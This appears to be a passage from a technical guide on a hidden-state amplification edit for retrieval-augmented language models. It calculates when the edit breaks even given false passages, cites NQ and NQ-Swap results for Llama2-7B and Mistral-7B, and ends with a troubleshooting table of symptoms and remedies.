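With a gain of g points on correct passages and a loss of d points on false ones, the edit breaks even when the share of false passages is

g / (g + d).

Here that is 2 / (2 + 16), or 11%. If only 5% of the passages were false, the edit would gain 19 answers and lose 8.

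This edit would pass PRISM's five-point limit if the company applied the limit to overall accuracy, which falls by only 0.7 points, but it would fail on false passages alone, where accuracy falls by 16 points. A sensible policy is to apply the limit to each set separately and also require a gain when the sets are combined in their real proportions.

The published CaLE scores allow a rough estimate of the break-even point in real models. With α = 3 at layer 26, Llama2-7B gained 2.35 points on NQ, but its rate of false answers on NQ-Swap rose by 5.05 points. If each of those false answers replaced a true one, the edit breaks even when 32% of passages are false. For Mistral-7B at layer 25, the figure is 44%. If some replaced other errors instead, the break-even points are higher.

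Tuning on NQ-Swap lowers this margin. Layer 15 was the best choice on NQ-Swap, but with the edit at that layer, Llama2-7B gave 10.10 points more false answers. Even if the gain on NQ were as large as at layer 26, the break-even share would fall to 19%. An edit tuned on conflicting documents is therefore suitable only if those documents are usually right.

### Symptoms and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy | Evidence for hidden-state amplification |
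|---|---|---|---|
| More answers match the passage, but fewer are true | False passages | Check sources; leave the edit off for unreliable ones | Direct: more false answers on NQ-Swap |
| Names or dates come from irrelevant passages | The chosen layer favours words from the passage | Set a minimum relevance score; remove distracting text | Inferred from steering |
| The model gets known facts wrong without a passage | The edit weakens late layers that help recall | Leave the edit off when there is no passage | Inferred from the arithmetic |
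| The average score is steady, but many answers change | Repairs and damage cancel out | Count them separately; try a smaller factor or amplify fewer questions | Inferred from an attention edit |
| The answer is the wrong name from the right passage | A distractor already leads at the chosen layer | Try another layer or a smaller factor | Inferred from the arithmetic |
| Text repeats, words break or a program can't parse the output | The edit weakens late layers at too many tokens | Amplify only the first answer tokens; use the unedited model for long text | Inferred from steering |
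| The facts are right, but the conclusion is wrong | Later reasoning steps receive weakened results | Use a later layer or a smaller factor | Inferred; accuracy on StrategyQA rose |
| Multiplying after the last layer changes the probabilities | The hook is in the wrong place, or the model has no final normalisation | Move the hook; check the architecture | Follows from the arithmetic |
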